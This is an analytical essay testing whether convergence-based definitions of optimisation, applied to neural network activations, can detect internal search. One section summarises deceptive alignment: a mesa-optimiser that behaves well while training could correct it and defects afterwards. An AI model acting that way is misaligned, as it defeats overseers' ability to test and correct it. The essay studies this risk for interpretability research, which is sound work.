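# Basin-of-attraction definitions of optimisation applied to neural network internals

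## Two definitions of optimisation, by convergence and by search

In computing, optimisation means looking for the value, design or plan that does best on some measure. Engineers produce neural networks by optimisation, using a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers until the network performs its task well. It is harder to say whether the finished network also optimises when it runs, partly because AI safety researchers use the word in two ways. On one influential definition, a system optimises if it moves from a wide range of starting points to a small set of end states and resumes that course after a disturbance. An observer can check this without knowing how the system works. On the other definition, a system optimises if it searches, meaning that it compares possible answers and picks one by some standard. If researchers could read and overwrite every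 number a network computes while it processes an input, and found that these numbers kept converging on the same few states, would that show that the network was searching, or would a network that merely applies learned rules pass the same test?

### The definition by convergence

The convergence definition comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a broad set of configurations to a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

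Flint's *configurations* are all the physical states the system could be in. For a computer running a program, a configuration is the arrangement of matter in the whole machine, because Flint wants the analysis to cover a complete system, both what does the optimising and what it acts on. The *basin of attraction* is the set of configurations from which the system ends up in the *target set*. The target set has to be smaller than the basin, since otherwise the system is only staying where it already was, but Flint gives no figure for how much smaller. A *perturbation* is a change to the configuration while the process is under way. The system must still head for the same target set after some perturbations, though not necessarily all. A system that withstands more kinds of change, and larger ones, is more robust, which is why Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree.

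A building crew with a blueprint fits the convergence definition, because if someone takes down a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it in the morning. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also fits. Billiard balls bouncing around a table do not fit, even though they always come to rest, because moving one of them in mid-course changes where they all stop. A satellite does not fit either, because a push puts it into a new orbit.

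Flint's main example from computing is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, a method that moves a guess downhill on some function in small steps. The function is (x² − 2)², which is zero exactly where x² = 2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). The program starts with the estimate x = 1 and repeats the update

x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

until the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸ in size. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004, and after another step to about 1.008. Near the answer, each step removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error. After roughly 1,300 steps the estimate lies within a billionth of √2 and the program stops.

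Suppose someone pauses the program halfway with a debugger and overwrites the estimate with 5. The next step computes the slope at 5, which is 460, and moves the estimate to 4.54. Later steps bring it back down to √2. The change affects the route and the number of steps but not the answer. Flint points out that this is unusual. In most code, overwriting a variable during a run either has no effect because nothing reads the variable again, crashes the program, or makes the output wrong. For example, if someone adds 100 to the running total while a program is adding up a column of figures, the final total will be 100 too high because no later step corrects it.

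Flint writes that the square-root program's first estimate can be any number, but the code implies a narrower basin. From −1 the estimate goes to −√2, where the function is also zero. From 0 the program halts and returns 0, because the slope there is zero. From any start further than about 22.4 from zero, each step overshoots by more than it corrects, so the estimate grows without limit. These limits are consistent with the definition, since Flint holds that every basin has an edge. But calling the program "robust" is incomplete without specifying the range and kind of disturbance. For example, the program still works if the estimate is changed to 5, but not if the step size is changed to 5.

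A reviewer commenting on Flint's essay objects that the clause about perturbations is redundant. A perturbation that leaves the system inside its basin only moves it to another starting point, and the system reaches the target set from every starting point in the basin. Without the clause, the definition describes an attractor, a standard concept in dynamical systems theory. The reviewer is right about the square-root program, because only the estimate changes between steps, so overwriting it with 5 at step 600 has the same effect as starting at 5. The objection is weaker for a process whose rule changes over time, because the same state can then lead to different places depending on when it occurs.

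### The definition by search

A year before Flint's essay, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined an optimiser by what happens inside it. Under this definition, a system is an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for elements that score high on an objective that it explicitly represents. A clear example is a chess program that generates possible lines of play, evaluates the resulting positions and plays the move with the best prospects.

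Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, and that useful behaviour alone is not enough. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search algorithm; its designer did the searching. Flint also denies that the bottle cap optimises, but his reason is that the water started inside the bottle and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

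The two definitions disagree about whether plants are optimisers. A tree is one of Flint's best examples of an optimising system, because it grows back towards full size after losing a branch or even its trunk. Hubinger and colleagues don't count plants as optimisers, because plants only carry out rules that evolution selected in advance.

The square-root program also meets, or nearly meets, the search definition of an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues count the training of a network as a search through possible parameter settings, and Flint's program applies the same method, gradient descent, to a single number. At each step, though, the program calculates (x² − 2)² without using the result, and updates its estimate using only the slope. Anyone who takes search to mean scoring candidates and selecting by the score could fairly say that the program does not search. *Searching for Search*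 (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) lists gradient descent among the processes that not everyone counts as search, and how sharp the category is remains in dispute.

The definitions also apply to different things. Flint's applies to whole systems, while the search definition applies to a component, typically a trained network considered apart from its surroundings. Flint warns against picking out part of a system and asking whether that part is the optimiser. For example, a person who works to make money needs a liver to do it, but it isn't useful to ask whether the liver is doing the optimising. Looking for convergence among the numbers inside a network therefore uses Flint's definition for a purpose it was not made for.

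The alternative to internal search is a *heuristic*, a learned rule that maps situations to good outputs without comparing candidates when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. They suggest that many networks of their time were collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it, so the search can be done during training. They use the term *mesa-optimiser* for a trained network that itself performs internal search for an objective of its own. They use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", because the optimising happens one level below the training procedure.

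They offer a toy model of when training would produce one. Measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Training supplies P bits in all. It must prepare the network for N different situations, each of which requires a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of the supply, and training has to spread the rest over the N situations. The total that goes into any one situation is therefore

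(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If each bit of search at run time requires ten bits of optimisation in training, more search is worthwhile when the number of situations, N, is greater than ten. With fewer situations, learning a good rule for each is better. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications, but it gives a reason to expect search in networks that meet very varied tasks.

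### Why the distinction matters for safety

If a network searches, something inside it serves as the standard by which it selects. Researchers could in principle find and read that standard before anyone relied on the network. This would be useful because no programmer wrote the standard, and training may produce one that gives good results on the training examples but not elsewhere. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrates this with the human taste for sweet food, which helped our ancestors find scarce nutrients but now makes many of us overweight.

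In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Evan Hubinger gives a more mechanical example. Developers train a network to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then give it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The network might fail to navigate the larger mazes, find its way to the exit, or navigate skilfully to the arrow because it had learned the objective "reach the arrow". Developers cannot tell from its earlier performance which will happen, because the arrow and the exit were always in the same place during training. The last outcome is the one that worries safety researchers, because the network's competence carries over to the new mazes but the intended goal does not.

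Daniel Filan, the interviewer, suggested that it might be easier to judge networks by behaviour, given that training selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger replied that behaviour in training doesn't settle the question, because a network with an internal objective and a network made up of heuristics can give identical results throughout training and then generalise very differently. He mentioned OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level and clearly looked to spectators as if it was trying to win. Nobody could then look inside such a system to check, but Hubinger guessed that it consisted largely of heuristics that training had selected because they won games, with no coherent objective.

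Hubinger and colleagues regard deceptive alignment as especially dangerous. A mesa-optimiser that can model the training process, and whose objective extends beyond the end of training, would have a reason to behave well while bad behaviour would be corrected, and to stop afterwards. If this occurred, behavioural tests would be least informative where the stakes were highest, so a way to recognise search from a network's internals would be very useful.

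One weakness of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is its assumption that search brings with it a coherent objective. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one. Hubinger adds in the AXRP interview that models other than mesa-optimisers might also cause concern. A network without internal search can still do damage, but it has no represented objective for researchers to look for.

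### What happens inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic operations arranged in *layers*, each of which works on the results of the layers before it. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*. The network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations are* the numbers it computes for each input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a shared vector called the *residual stream*. Each layer usually has its own weights, and information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the network can take in one pass. Because of this limit, NicholasKees and janus doubt that transformers could run some familiar search algorithms.

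A *looped network* applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its own state. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network runs through its three main layers three times before each move. The researchers could read its plans directly from its activations, some of which mark, square by square, which way the network will push a box. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, shrink back when they meet an obstacle, and suppress weaker routes that conflict with them. The network learned to plan by being rewarded for solving puzzles.

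Search and heuristics can also occur together. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the 15-layer transformer that picks moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They read off the move it would have chosen if the computation had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move appeared at some intermediate layer but was gone from the final output, although the network still represented and used the moves that would follow it. The late layers had shifted towards safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counter this shift, the network found the winning move again in 71.7 per cent of such puzzles. Asking whether a network like this searches is too coarse, because part of its computation looks ahead and another part can overrule the result.

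Under what this report calls the *convergence criterion*, a computation counts as optimising if its activations meet Flint's definition of an optimising system. It is unclear whether an ordinary image classifier meets this criterion. Flint lists a feedforward network that identifies faces, one whose layers run once each in a fixed order, as an AI system that is not an optimising system. Yet NicholasKees and janus observe that a classifier takes in a huge variety of images, full of noise and irrelevant detail, and narrows them down layer by layer to a single prediction. Described that way, it looks like a system moving from a broad basin to a small target set, though hardly anyone would say that it is searching. The answer depends on what counts as a configuration, a target and a disturbance inside a network, which Flint's essay does not settle.

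## What must be fixed before the definition applies to activations

Suppose a language model has read "The capital of France is", and a researcher overwrites some of its activations halfway through the computation, but the model still produces "Paris". Whether this is an optimising system in Flint's sense depends on which numbers we choose as the configuration, which sequence of steps we count as time, which outcomes we include in the target set and which disturbances we require the system to withstand. We have to make these choices before we can apply the definition.

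A researcher must first choose what counts as the configuration. A transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate residual stream for each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, the stream at one token position is a list of 4,096 numbers. The configuration could be that single list, the lists at all positions together, or, as Flint would prefer, the physical state of the whole machine. If the configuration is the list at one position, the other positions are part of its surroundings and may help to restore it.

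Time could be measured in layers of one forward pass, iterations of a looped network, or tokens that a model writes. A disturbance can disappear on one of these timescales and persist on another. For example, if overwriting an activation changes one word of the model's answer, that word stays in the text and influences everything the model writes afterwards. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measures only the immediate change in the model's next-token probabilities, and warns that this does not test the model's behaviour over longer stretches.

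The target set could contain only the answer "Paris", or it could contain the name of any capital city. If a researcher replaces all the activations at some layer with those from the prompt "The capital of Italy is" and the model produces "Rome", the result is outside the narrower set but inside the wider one. Both choices are legitimate, because Flint allows a target set to have several members and a perturbation to send the system to a different member, as when a pruned tree grows back in a different shape.

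Finally, the researcher must specify which disturbances count. The square-root program qualifies even though only one of its variables can safely change, so a network would not have to withstand every disturbance either. This report uses *state perturbation* to mean overwriting activations while the input stays the same. Changing the weights is more like rewriting the program. The size of a state perturbation is also hard to judge. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification*, scrambling about four dimensions of the residual stream changed the next-token probabilities about as much as halving the values along thousands of other dimensions (0.052 against 0.047 nats, on a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions).

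### Layers that see only the current state

In an ordinary feedforward network, time runs through the layers. Write h_l for the state at layer l, including all token positions, and f_l for what that layer does to it. Then

h_{l+1} = f_l(h_l), for l = 0, 1, …, L − 1.

The input determines h_0, and the answer comes from h_L. Each layer applies a different map, and there are only L steps.

Another way to do Flint's task of finding √2 is to take the natural logarithm of 2, halve it, and raise e to the power of the result. The successive states are 2, 0.693, 0.347 and 1.414. If someone overwrites 0.693 with 1.099, the logarithm of 3, the remaining steps give 0.549 and then 1.732, which is √3. Those steps work correctly, but the calculation no longer contains the number 2, so no later step could bring the answer back to √2.

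The same is true of any network of this form. Let h_l(A) and h_l(B) be the states that inputs A and B produce at layer l. If a researcher overwrites h_l(A) with h_l(B), the next state is f_l(h_l(B)), which is h_{l+1}(B), and so on up to h_L(B). The run continues as if the input had been B, which is why the model with the French prompt went on to produce "Rome". If A and B have different answers, the network cannot return to A's answer, however good it is at correcting errors.

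Recovery from smaller disturbances is still possible, because layers can send many nearby states to the same output. A state slightly away from h_l(A) may therefore still lead to A's answer. Other inputs limit how large these disturbances can be. Suppose every state within a distance r_A of h_l(A) leads to A's answer, and every state within r_B of h_l(B) leads to B's. The two regions cannot overlap, so r_A + r_B cannot exceed the distance between h_l(A) and h_l(B). A network that has to keep many different answers apart at some layer can therefore tolerate only limited noise there, unless it spreads their states far apart.

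Because each layer applies a different map, there is no single basin of attraction. A state that leads to "Paris" from layer 5 may lead somewhere else from layer 20, so experimenters have to specify the layer at which they intervened. The network also stops after L steps, so nobody can check whether the state would have stayed in the target set. *The ground of optimization* suggests asking only whether a system tends towards its target set up to some time T, which helps with this second problem. Flint proposed this because every physical system eventually runs down, but T could equally be the last layer.

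### Loops that see the input again

A looped network can receive the input x at every step:

h_{t+1} = F(h_t; x).

In Flint's square-root program, the number 2 corresponds to x. Every pass through the loop uses 2 to calculate the slope, so the program loses nothing it needs when it overwrites the estimate.

Suppose a simpler rule moves the state halfway towards the input at each step, so that h_{t+1} = (h_t + x)/2, and the input x is 8. If the state is overwritten with 0, it moves to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5. If it is overwritten with 3, the value it would approach if the input were 3, it moves to 5.5, 6.75 and 7.375. Both sequences approach 8, so under this rule a state taken from a run on another input is just another starting point.

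The rule works because it brings any two states closer together. Suppose there is some number c below 1 such that, for every pair of states h and h′,

‖F(h; x) − F(h′; x)‖ ≤ c · ‖h − h′‖.

Then at most a fraction cⁿ of any difference remains after n steps, and all runs with the same x approach the same *fixed point*, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. In the example, c is one half. Supplying x at every step doesn't guarantee this convergence. F might not depend on x, or might amplify differences, or might have several fixed points for the same x, and only experiments can show what a trained network does. The fixed point also usually depends on x, so the target set usually changes when x changes.

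The repeated input matters more here than the repeated map. A looped network that receives x only at the start follows h_{t+1} = F(h_t), and the argument about swapping states applies to it unchanged. But a feedforward network whose layers all read the original input could recover from a swap, even though each layer applies a different map.

A transformer is an intermediate case if the configuration is a single token position. Its layers include *attention*, an operation that brings in information from other positions. In a typical language model these are the earlier ones, so the vector at position i follows

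h_{l+1}^i = f_l(h_l^i; h_l^j for all j < i).

The untouched positions now play part of the role of x. If someone overwrites the vector at "is" in an early layer, later layers can still read the necessary information from the position of "France".

They cannot do the same if someone overwrites the vector at "France", because in the earliest layers no other position contains that information. Later positions read the disturbed vector, so the disturbance spreads. *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (2024) studies this spread by shrinking the vector at one position by a chosen fraction and comparing all positions with an undisturbed run at successive points in the network.

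The token positions that hold the relevant information also change with depth. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes an experiment on a Llama 3 model whose stored facts had been edited. The researchers intervened on the residual stream, using an ordinary prompt and the same prompt with hostile text added, to see which positions affected the prediction. The last token of the subject (the thing the prompt is about) mattered mainly in the earlier layers, and the last token of the prompt mainly in the later ones. This suggests that a disturbance at the end of the prompt is easier to repair in early layers, before the answer has moved there, and that overwriting the subject in a late layer may do very little, because later positions already hold its information.

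### Why a disturbance can leave no trace

If a disturbance has no effect because no later step uses the overwritten numbers, the system hasn't recovered from anything. In the square-root program, by contrast, overwriting the estimate changes every later step, but the answer still comes out right.

In networks a disturbance can also become *diluted*, because the residual stream tends to grow as the layers add to it. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.2 1B the average length of the vector rises from 9.26 at the first point measured to 941.86 at the last. An unaltered disturbance of length 1 would be about 11 per cent as long as the first vector and 0.1 per cent as long as the last. Layers in such models rescale the stream to a standard size before they read it, a step called *normalisation*, which shrinks the disturbance along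 with the rest of the vector, so by the last point it hardly affects anything even though it is still in the stream in full.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes that as the norm of the residual stream grows, it becomes harder for later layers to change the stream's direction, but that training can offset this dilution by giving those layers larger weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, the contributions of the last few layers seem to grow again.

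The remaining possibility is *correction*, in which later layers respond to the disturbance and undo it. Only this is what Flint means. The way a residual stream adds things up makes it possible to tell correction from the alternatives. Write u_k for what layer k adds to the stream. If a researcher adds a displacement δ at layer l, the final state differs from that of an undisturbed run by

Δ_L = δ + Σ Δu_k,

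where Δu_k is the change in what layer k adds and the sum runs over the remaining layers. If those layers add exactly what they would have added anyway, δ reaches the end intact. It disappears only if their changes add up to something close to −δ.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) works out what happens to a small disturbance at a single layer. If the matrix J describes how the layer's addition responds to a small change in the stream, the squared length of the disturbance after that layer is

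‖δ‖² + ‖Jδ‖² + 2δ·Jδ.

Neither of the first two terms can be negative, so the disturbance shrinks only if Jδ points far enough against δ for the last term to outweigh the second. A layer that doesn't respond to the disturbance leaves it unchanged. *Chaos in reason* argues that this is how disturbances can persist and eventually grow, even though normalisation limits the size of what each layer reads.

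To show correction, an experiment needs to measure how much of δ remains in its original direction, how large that remainder is relative to the whole stream, and whether the later layers have changed what they add. If δ keeps its full length but makes up a much smaller share of the stream, it has been diluted, and a proportionally larger disturbance should have an effect again. If δ still makes up a substantial share and nothing responds, the later layers probably don't use that direction. If δ is gone and the changes in what the later layers add account for the loss, those layers have removed it.

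Dilution and correction are easy to confuse. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, added a vector to its activations at one of them, and asked the model which one. The model was right up to 88 per cent of the time when they added the vector in an early layer, but did no better than chance beyond layer 8. They attribute this partly to the residual stream recovering from the disturbance. But for a given strength setting they added vectors of the same length at every layer, so a late addition was probably a smaller share of the stream to begin with. That could explain some of the difference without any correction.

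Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid this problem by turning the activation vector instead of adding to it. If a is the activation and d is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it, the disturbed activation is

a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · d.

The angle α sets the size of the disturbance without changing the vector's length. The experiments normally disturb layer 2 and measure the result at the second-to-last layer, so that as many layers as possible can respond. They also test random directions and differences between randomly paired activations. These differences are the stricter control because they vary in the same way as real activations but have no particular meaning.

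Keeping the length of the residual stream constant also guards against mistaking the effect of normalisation for repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that deleting the output of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) can shorten the residual stream by about 5 per cent when the head is in the last layer. Normalisation then enlarges everything that remains by about 5 per cent, which can make up for part of the loss even though no other component has responded. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) report something closer to correction in *The Hydra Effect*, where a different layer changes its output after they disable an attention layer.

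### Objections about the choice of space, target and measure

One commenter on Flint's essay objected that anyone can enlarge a basin of attraction through an arbitrary choice of configuration space. Adding k spare bits of memory that the system sets to zero at every step multiplies the number of starting configurations by 2^k, while the target set stays the same size. With enough spare bits, any system that reaches a target set looks like a powerful optimiser. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest configuration space, but conceded that observers might still disagree about which one is simplest.

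A neural network's architecture fixes the number of activations, so nobody can add spare bits, but training may already have produced something like them. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* finds that much of the first half of the network tends to erase what is in the residual stream. A layer that clears out old information will remove a disturbance along with it, and by the calculation above this would count as correction. A better solution than relying on the fixed number of activations is to require that the disturbance first change something that matters for the answer, as overwriting the estimate does in Flint's program. Spare bits that affect nothing would then not enlarge the basin, though information that the network uses before clearing it still could.

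An observer can also draw the target set around wherever the system ends up. One commenter made this point about satellites, which Flint does not count as optimising systems. Drag eventually brings a satellite down, so if the target set is wreckage on the ground, the satellite qualifies just as a ball in a valley does. Researchers would make the same mistake with a network if they ran the experiment and then counted every final state as part of the target set. They can avoid this by fixing the target set in advance, for example as the answer the undisturbed network gives, and then testing it on new inputs. If that answer is "Paris", they would still have to choose whether the target set is only "Paris" or any capital city, and the choice should depend on what they want to know.

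It is harder to say what makes a target set small. The obvious measure is its volume in activation space, but if a region in 4,096 dimensions shrinks by 1 per cent in every direction, its volume falls to 0.99^4096 of what it was, or about one part in 10¹⁸. Almost any contraction would therefore count as convergence to a tiny target set. Researchers could instead measure a region by how often ordinary inputs lead to it, but this would give little or no weight to states that arise only when someone overwrites activations, which are the states that perturbation experiments are about.

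Distance, like volume, is not a uniform measure, because moving equally far in two directions can affect the model very differently. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single threshold for deciding when a disturbance had a substantial effect. They abandoned it because some directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as others, measured by the effect on the model's output probabilities. In some directions the effect never reached the threshold, while in others it did so almost immediately, so they set a separate threshold for each pair of directions. A basin of this shape has no single meaningful width. I don't think any one measure is right in general, so the best a researcher can do is state which one they used and check whether others give the same result.

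The word "towards" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the state gets steadily closer to the target set, or only that it arrives there by some deadline. The logarithm method for finding √2 meets only the second condition, because its successive states are 0.586, 0.721, 1.068 and 0 away from the answer. If arriving is enough, the deadline excludes nothing in a feedforward network, because every run produces some output after L layers. If getting closer is required, the result depends on how distance is measured. As the stream grows, two states can move apart in absolute terms while the angle between them narrows. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked their results using straight-line distance, an angle-based distance and output probabilities, and the findings held for all three.

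### What follows from analysing the whole machine

Flint would object to treating activations as a complete system. In *The ground of optimization*, he discusses a computer running gradient descent and rejects using the possible values of the estimate as the configuration space, because this would single out an inert part that something else is optimising. Activations seem to be inert in the same sense, since they are numbers in memory that cannot change without the program, the weights and the hardware.

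Researchers can respect this objection and still run experiments on activations by taking the whole machine as the configuration and disturbing only the memory cells that hold activations. Flint already accepts systems that are robust along only a few dimensions, and suggests analysing a system on the condition that something outside it supplies the power. Researchers could similarly assume that the weights and the program stay fixed.

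But a positive result would then show only that a machine running these weights on this input is an optimising system that withstands certain changes to its activations. It would not show that the network, or some group of layers inside it, is an optimiser. Anyone looking for a mesa-optimiser is asking the kind of question about parts that Flint warns against.

Flint recognises that some systems divide more neatly than others, and uses the term *duality* for the extent to which one part optimises another. A robot moving a vase will retrieve the vase if someone pushes it aside, but a small change to the robot's code may stop the robot altogether. The square-root program divides similarly, into an estimate and the code that improves it. A transformer divides less neatly. Its weights stay fixed while the activations change, but the activations at one position also help determine what attention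 does at another, so the activations are partly the optimiser as well as what is being optimised.

A study of activations can also leave out too much of the network's environment. When the looped network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied plays Sokoban, each move changes the puzzle, which then becomes the next input. The network and puzzle together might reliably reach a solved position, even after someone moves a box, without the activations ever settling. The activations might also settle before every move while the network fails to solve the puzzle.

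## A ball in a bowl, or convergence without search

If a researcher made all these choices and found that a network's activations converge, this would not settle whether the network searches. A ball in a bowl shows why. The ball can start anywhere in the bowl and comes to rest at the bottom, which is a tiny part of the space it could occupy. If someone nudges it on the way down, it still ends up there, so it meets every clause of Flint's definition. But the ball never compares the bottom with anywhere else. Gravity pulls it downhill, and friction slows it to a stop. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show that a system compares candidates, as a search would.

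In *The ground of optimization*, Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, though a weak one, because it withstands changes to the ball's position and velocity but very little else. Turning the ball into a cube, for example, would stop it rolling. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the slope, the robot moves the ball over it, whereas gravity alone would leave it stuck. The ball with the robot is a stronger optimising system because it withstands more kinds of disturbance, and Flint imagines a series of systems between the two. As with the robot and the vase, though, a small change to the robot's code could disable it, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill.

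The research group Dovetail gives much the same answer in its page *Defining optimization*. It concedes that most attempts to define optimisation will include any system with an attractor, and that very simple systems of this kind are not what interests people. It accepts attractors as optimisers, under the heading "boring optimization", and treats agents as the more interesting class.

This reply is reasonable if the aim is a general theory of optimisation. A theory of what trees, building crews and gradient descent have in common can put the ball at the low end of the scale, just as a temperature scale includes cold things. But a test for search has to exclude the ball, and a low score doesn't do that. A high score isn't a reliable sign of search either, because a system can be robust without searching. One commenter on Flint's essay points out that a metal bar evens out its temperature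 from almost any starting distribution, and would still do so if someone removed a small piece of it. Removing a small piece of an AI system's computer could stop the system altogether, so by this standard the bar is more robust than the AI system.

Even the robot does not have to search. It could get the ball past the barrier by considering several routes and choosing the shortest, or by following a fixed rule such as "if the ball stops on a slope, lift it and put it down further along". In *Intentions*, a short chapter of his book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky similarly compares a rolling ball with Builder, a simple agent that stacks blocks. If someone knocks down Builder's tower, it builds another. Builder overcomes more complicated obstacles than the ball does, but it only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks.

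### Four mechanisms with the same trajectory

The case of the ball carries over to neural networks exactly. Take again the halving rule, which moves a state halfway to its input at each step, this time with a single activation h and a fixed number c in place of the input:

h ← 0.5h + 0.5c.

If c is 3 and h starts at 11, it moves to 7, 5, 4 and 3.5.

This update is a very simple network layer, with a weight of 0.5 and a bias (a constant that the layer adds) of 0.5c. It also describes a ball in a bowl of thick syrup. Let the height of the bowl at position h be ½(h − c)². If the syrup is thick enough, the ball never builds up momentum, and its speed depends only on the slope beneath it. In suitable units,

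dh/dt = −(h − c), so h(t) − c = (h(0) − c) · e^(−t).

The remaining distance halves every ln 2, or about 0.69, units of time, so the ball's positions measured at that interval are 11, 7, 5, 4 and 3.5.

Gradient descent on the same function also gives these numbers. The slope of ½(h − c)² is h − c, so a step of size 0.5 moves h to h − 0.5(h − c), which is 0.5h + 0.5c.

Some people don't count gradient descent as search, but a fourth mechanism does search on any definition. At each step, a program lists every number on a fine grid, thousands in all, as candidates for the next value of h. It scores each candidate g by an explicit objective, (g − h)² + (g − c)², and picks the candidate with the lowest score. This sum is smallest halfway between h and c, so from 11 the program chooses 7, then 5, then 4. Its trajectory matches the ball's until the distances become too small for the grid.

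A criterion based only on the trajectory of h must classify all four cases the same way, because the trajectories are identical. If it accepts them all, the ball and the layer are *false positives*, systems that meet the criterion although they don't search. If it rejects them all, the fourth program, which does search, is a *false negative*. Further experiments on h would not help, because from any given starting value, all four mechanisms move to the same next value. They also respond in the same way to a change in c, which is a problem for one proposed repair.

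The argument does depend on recording only h. The fourth program also has to store its candidates and their scores, which in a network would be activations too, so a researcher who recorded all of them could tell the program from the layer. But the evidence would then be the list of candidates and how the program uses it, and this evidence would be just as good if h never converged.

### Large contractions by trivial means

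A system that doesn't search can narrow down the possibilities by many more bits, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, than one that does. Suppose a layer has 100 activations, each with its own c, and applies the halving rule to all of them. After ten steps, any region of starting states is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times narrower in each of its 100 dimensions. Its volume has shrunk by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 1,000 bits. A program that examined a billion candidates and kept the best one would achieve about 30 bits.

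Ten more steps would bring the layer to 2,000 bits, though it would still only be halving. This is partly a fault of using volume, but it also shows that such figures measure how much information about its starting state the layer has erased. Because its weights and biases fix the end state in advance, the layer can erase any amount of information without selecting anything.

A whole network can behave like this without any training. Suppose each layer takes 100 activations, multiplies them by a matrix of random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation 0.025, adds random biases, and applies the function tanh, which never moves two numbers further apart. A random matrix of this size and scale shortens every vector to about half its length or less. After 20 layers, the distance between any two states is therefore at most about a millionth of what it was at the start, and the network gives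 practically the same output for every input.

Such a network is useless, but it does very well on the convergence criterion. Its basin contains every input, and its target set is almost a single point. Unlike the model with the French prompt, it even recovers when a researcher replaces the state for input A with the state for input B, because both inputs produce the same answer. A network that gives different answers to different inputs must fail some of these tests. The more disturbances the criterion requires a feedforward network to withstand, the more it favours networks that discard their input.

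Attention can cause another kind of collapse. At its simplest, it replaces the vector at each token position with a weighted average of the vectors at several positions. Suppose two positions hold the numbers 10 and 0. In every layer, the first position's new value is 70 per cent of its own value plus 30 per cent of the second's, and the second's is 40 per cent of the first's value plus 60 per cent of its own. The values become 7 and 4, then 6.1 and 5.2, then 5.83 and 5.56. Each layer shrinks the gap to 30 per cent of its previous size, and both values approach 5.71. Researchers call this *rank collapse* because a table with one row per position ends up with the same numbers in every row, which gives it a rank of one.

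If someone overwrites one of the two numbers, the numbers still converge, but on a different value. The system therefore meets the definition if the target set contains every state in which the positions agree. Adding each layer's output to a residual stream slows the convergence. In the example, the gap then grows by 30 per cent at each layer while the value the positions have in common doubles, so the gap as a share of that value falls by 35 per cent per layer, compared with 70 per cent without the residual stream. A test that measured the angle between the vectors at different positions could show steady convergence in a network that was only averaging.

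### Hopfield networks

The examples so far are easy to judge, because nobody would say that a random network searches. The networks that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 are harder to classify. Each unit in a Hopfield network is either +1 or −1, and each pair of units i and j has a weight w_ij. To update a unit, the network multiplies the value of every other unit by the weight connecting the two, adds up the results, and sets the unit to +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. The state s of the whole network has an *energy*

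E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j,

where the sum runs over all pairs. If the units update one at a time, each update gives the unit whichever value makes the energy lower. The energy therefore never rises, and the network eventually settles.

A Hopfield network can serve as a memory. To store two patterns A and B, the designer sets each weight to w_ij = A_i A_j + B_i B_j. Take eight units and the patterns

A = + + + + − − − −
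B = + + − − + + − −

Each pattern has an energy of −24. If the network starts from A with the first unit wrong, the energy is −12. The weighted total for that unit is +6, so the unit switches to +1, and the energy falls to −24. No other unit changes. All 256 possible states of the network lead to A, B, or one of those two patterns with every sign reversed. Starting from A with the first two units wrong, the network may end up at A or at the reverse of B, depending on which unit it updates first.

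The network clearly meets the convergence criterion, but its behaviour looks like recall. Given a damaged copy of a pattern, it returns the whole pattern, which the designer stored in the weights beforehand. A feedforward network can also repair damaged patterns, so the loop doesn't explain why the case is hard.

A Hopfield network's update rule can also solve problems whose answers the designer doesn't know. Suppose someone wants to divide a group of people into two teams and keep as many rivals apart as possible. They give each person a unit, with +1 for one team and −1 for the other, and set w_ij to −1 for each pair of rivals and 0 for every other pair. The energy is then the number of rival pairs on the same team minus the number on different teams. Each update puts one person on the team with fewer of their rivals. Computer scientists call this procedure *local search*. It may stop at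 a division that no single move improves, even though a better one exists.

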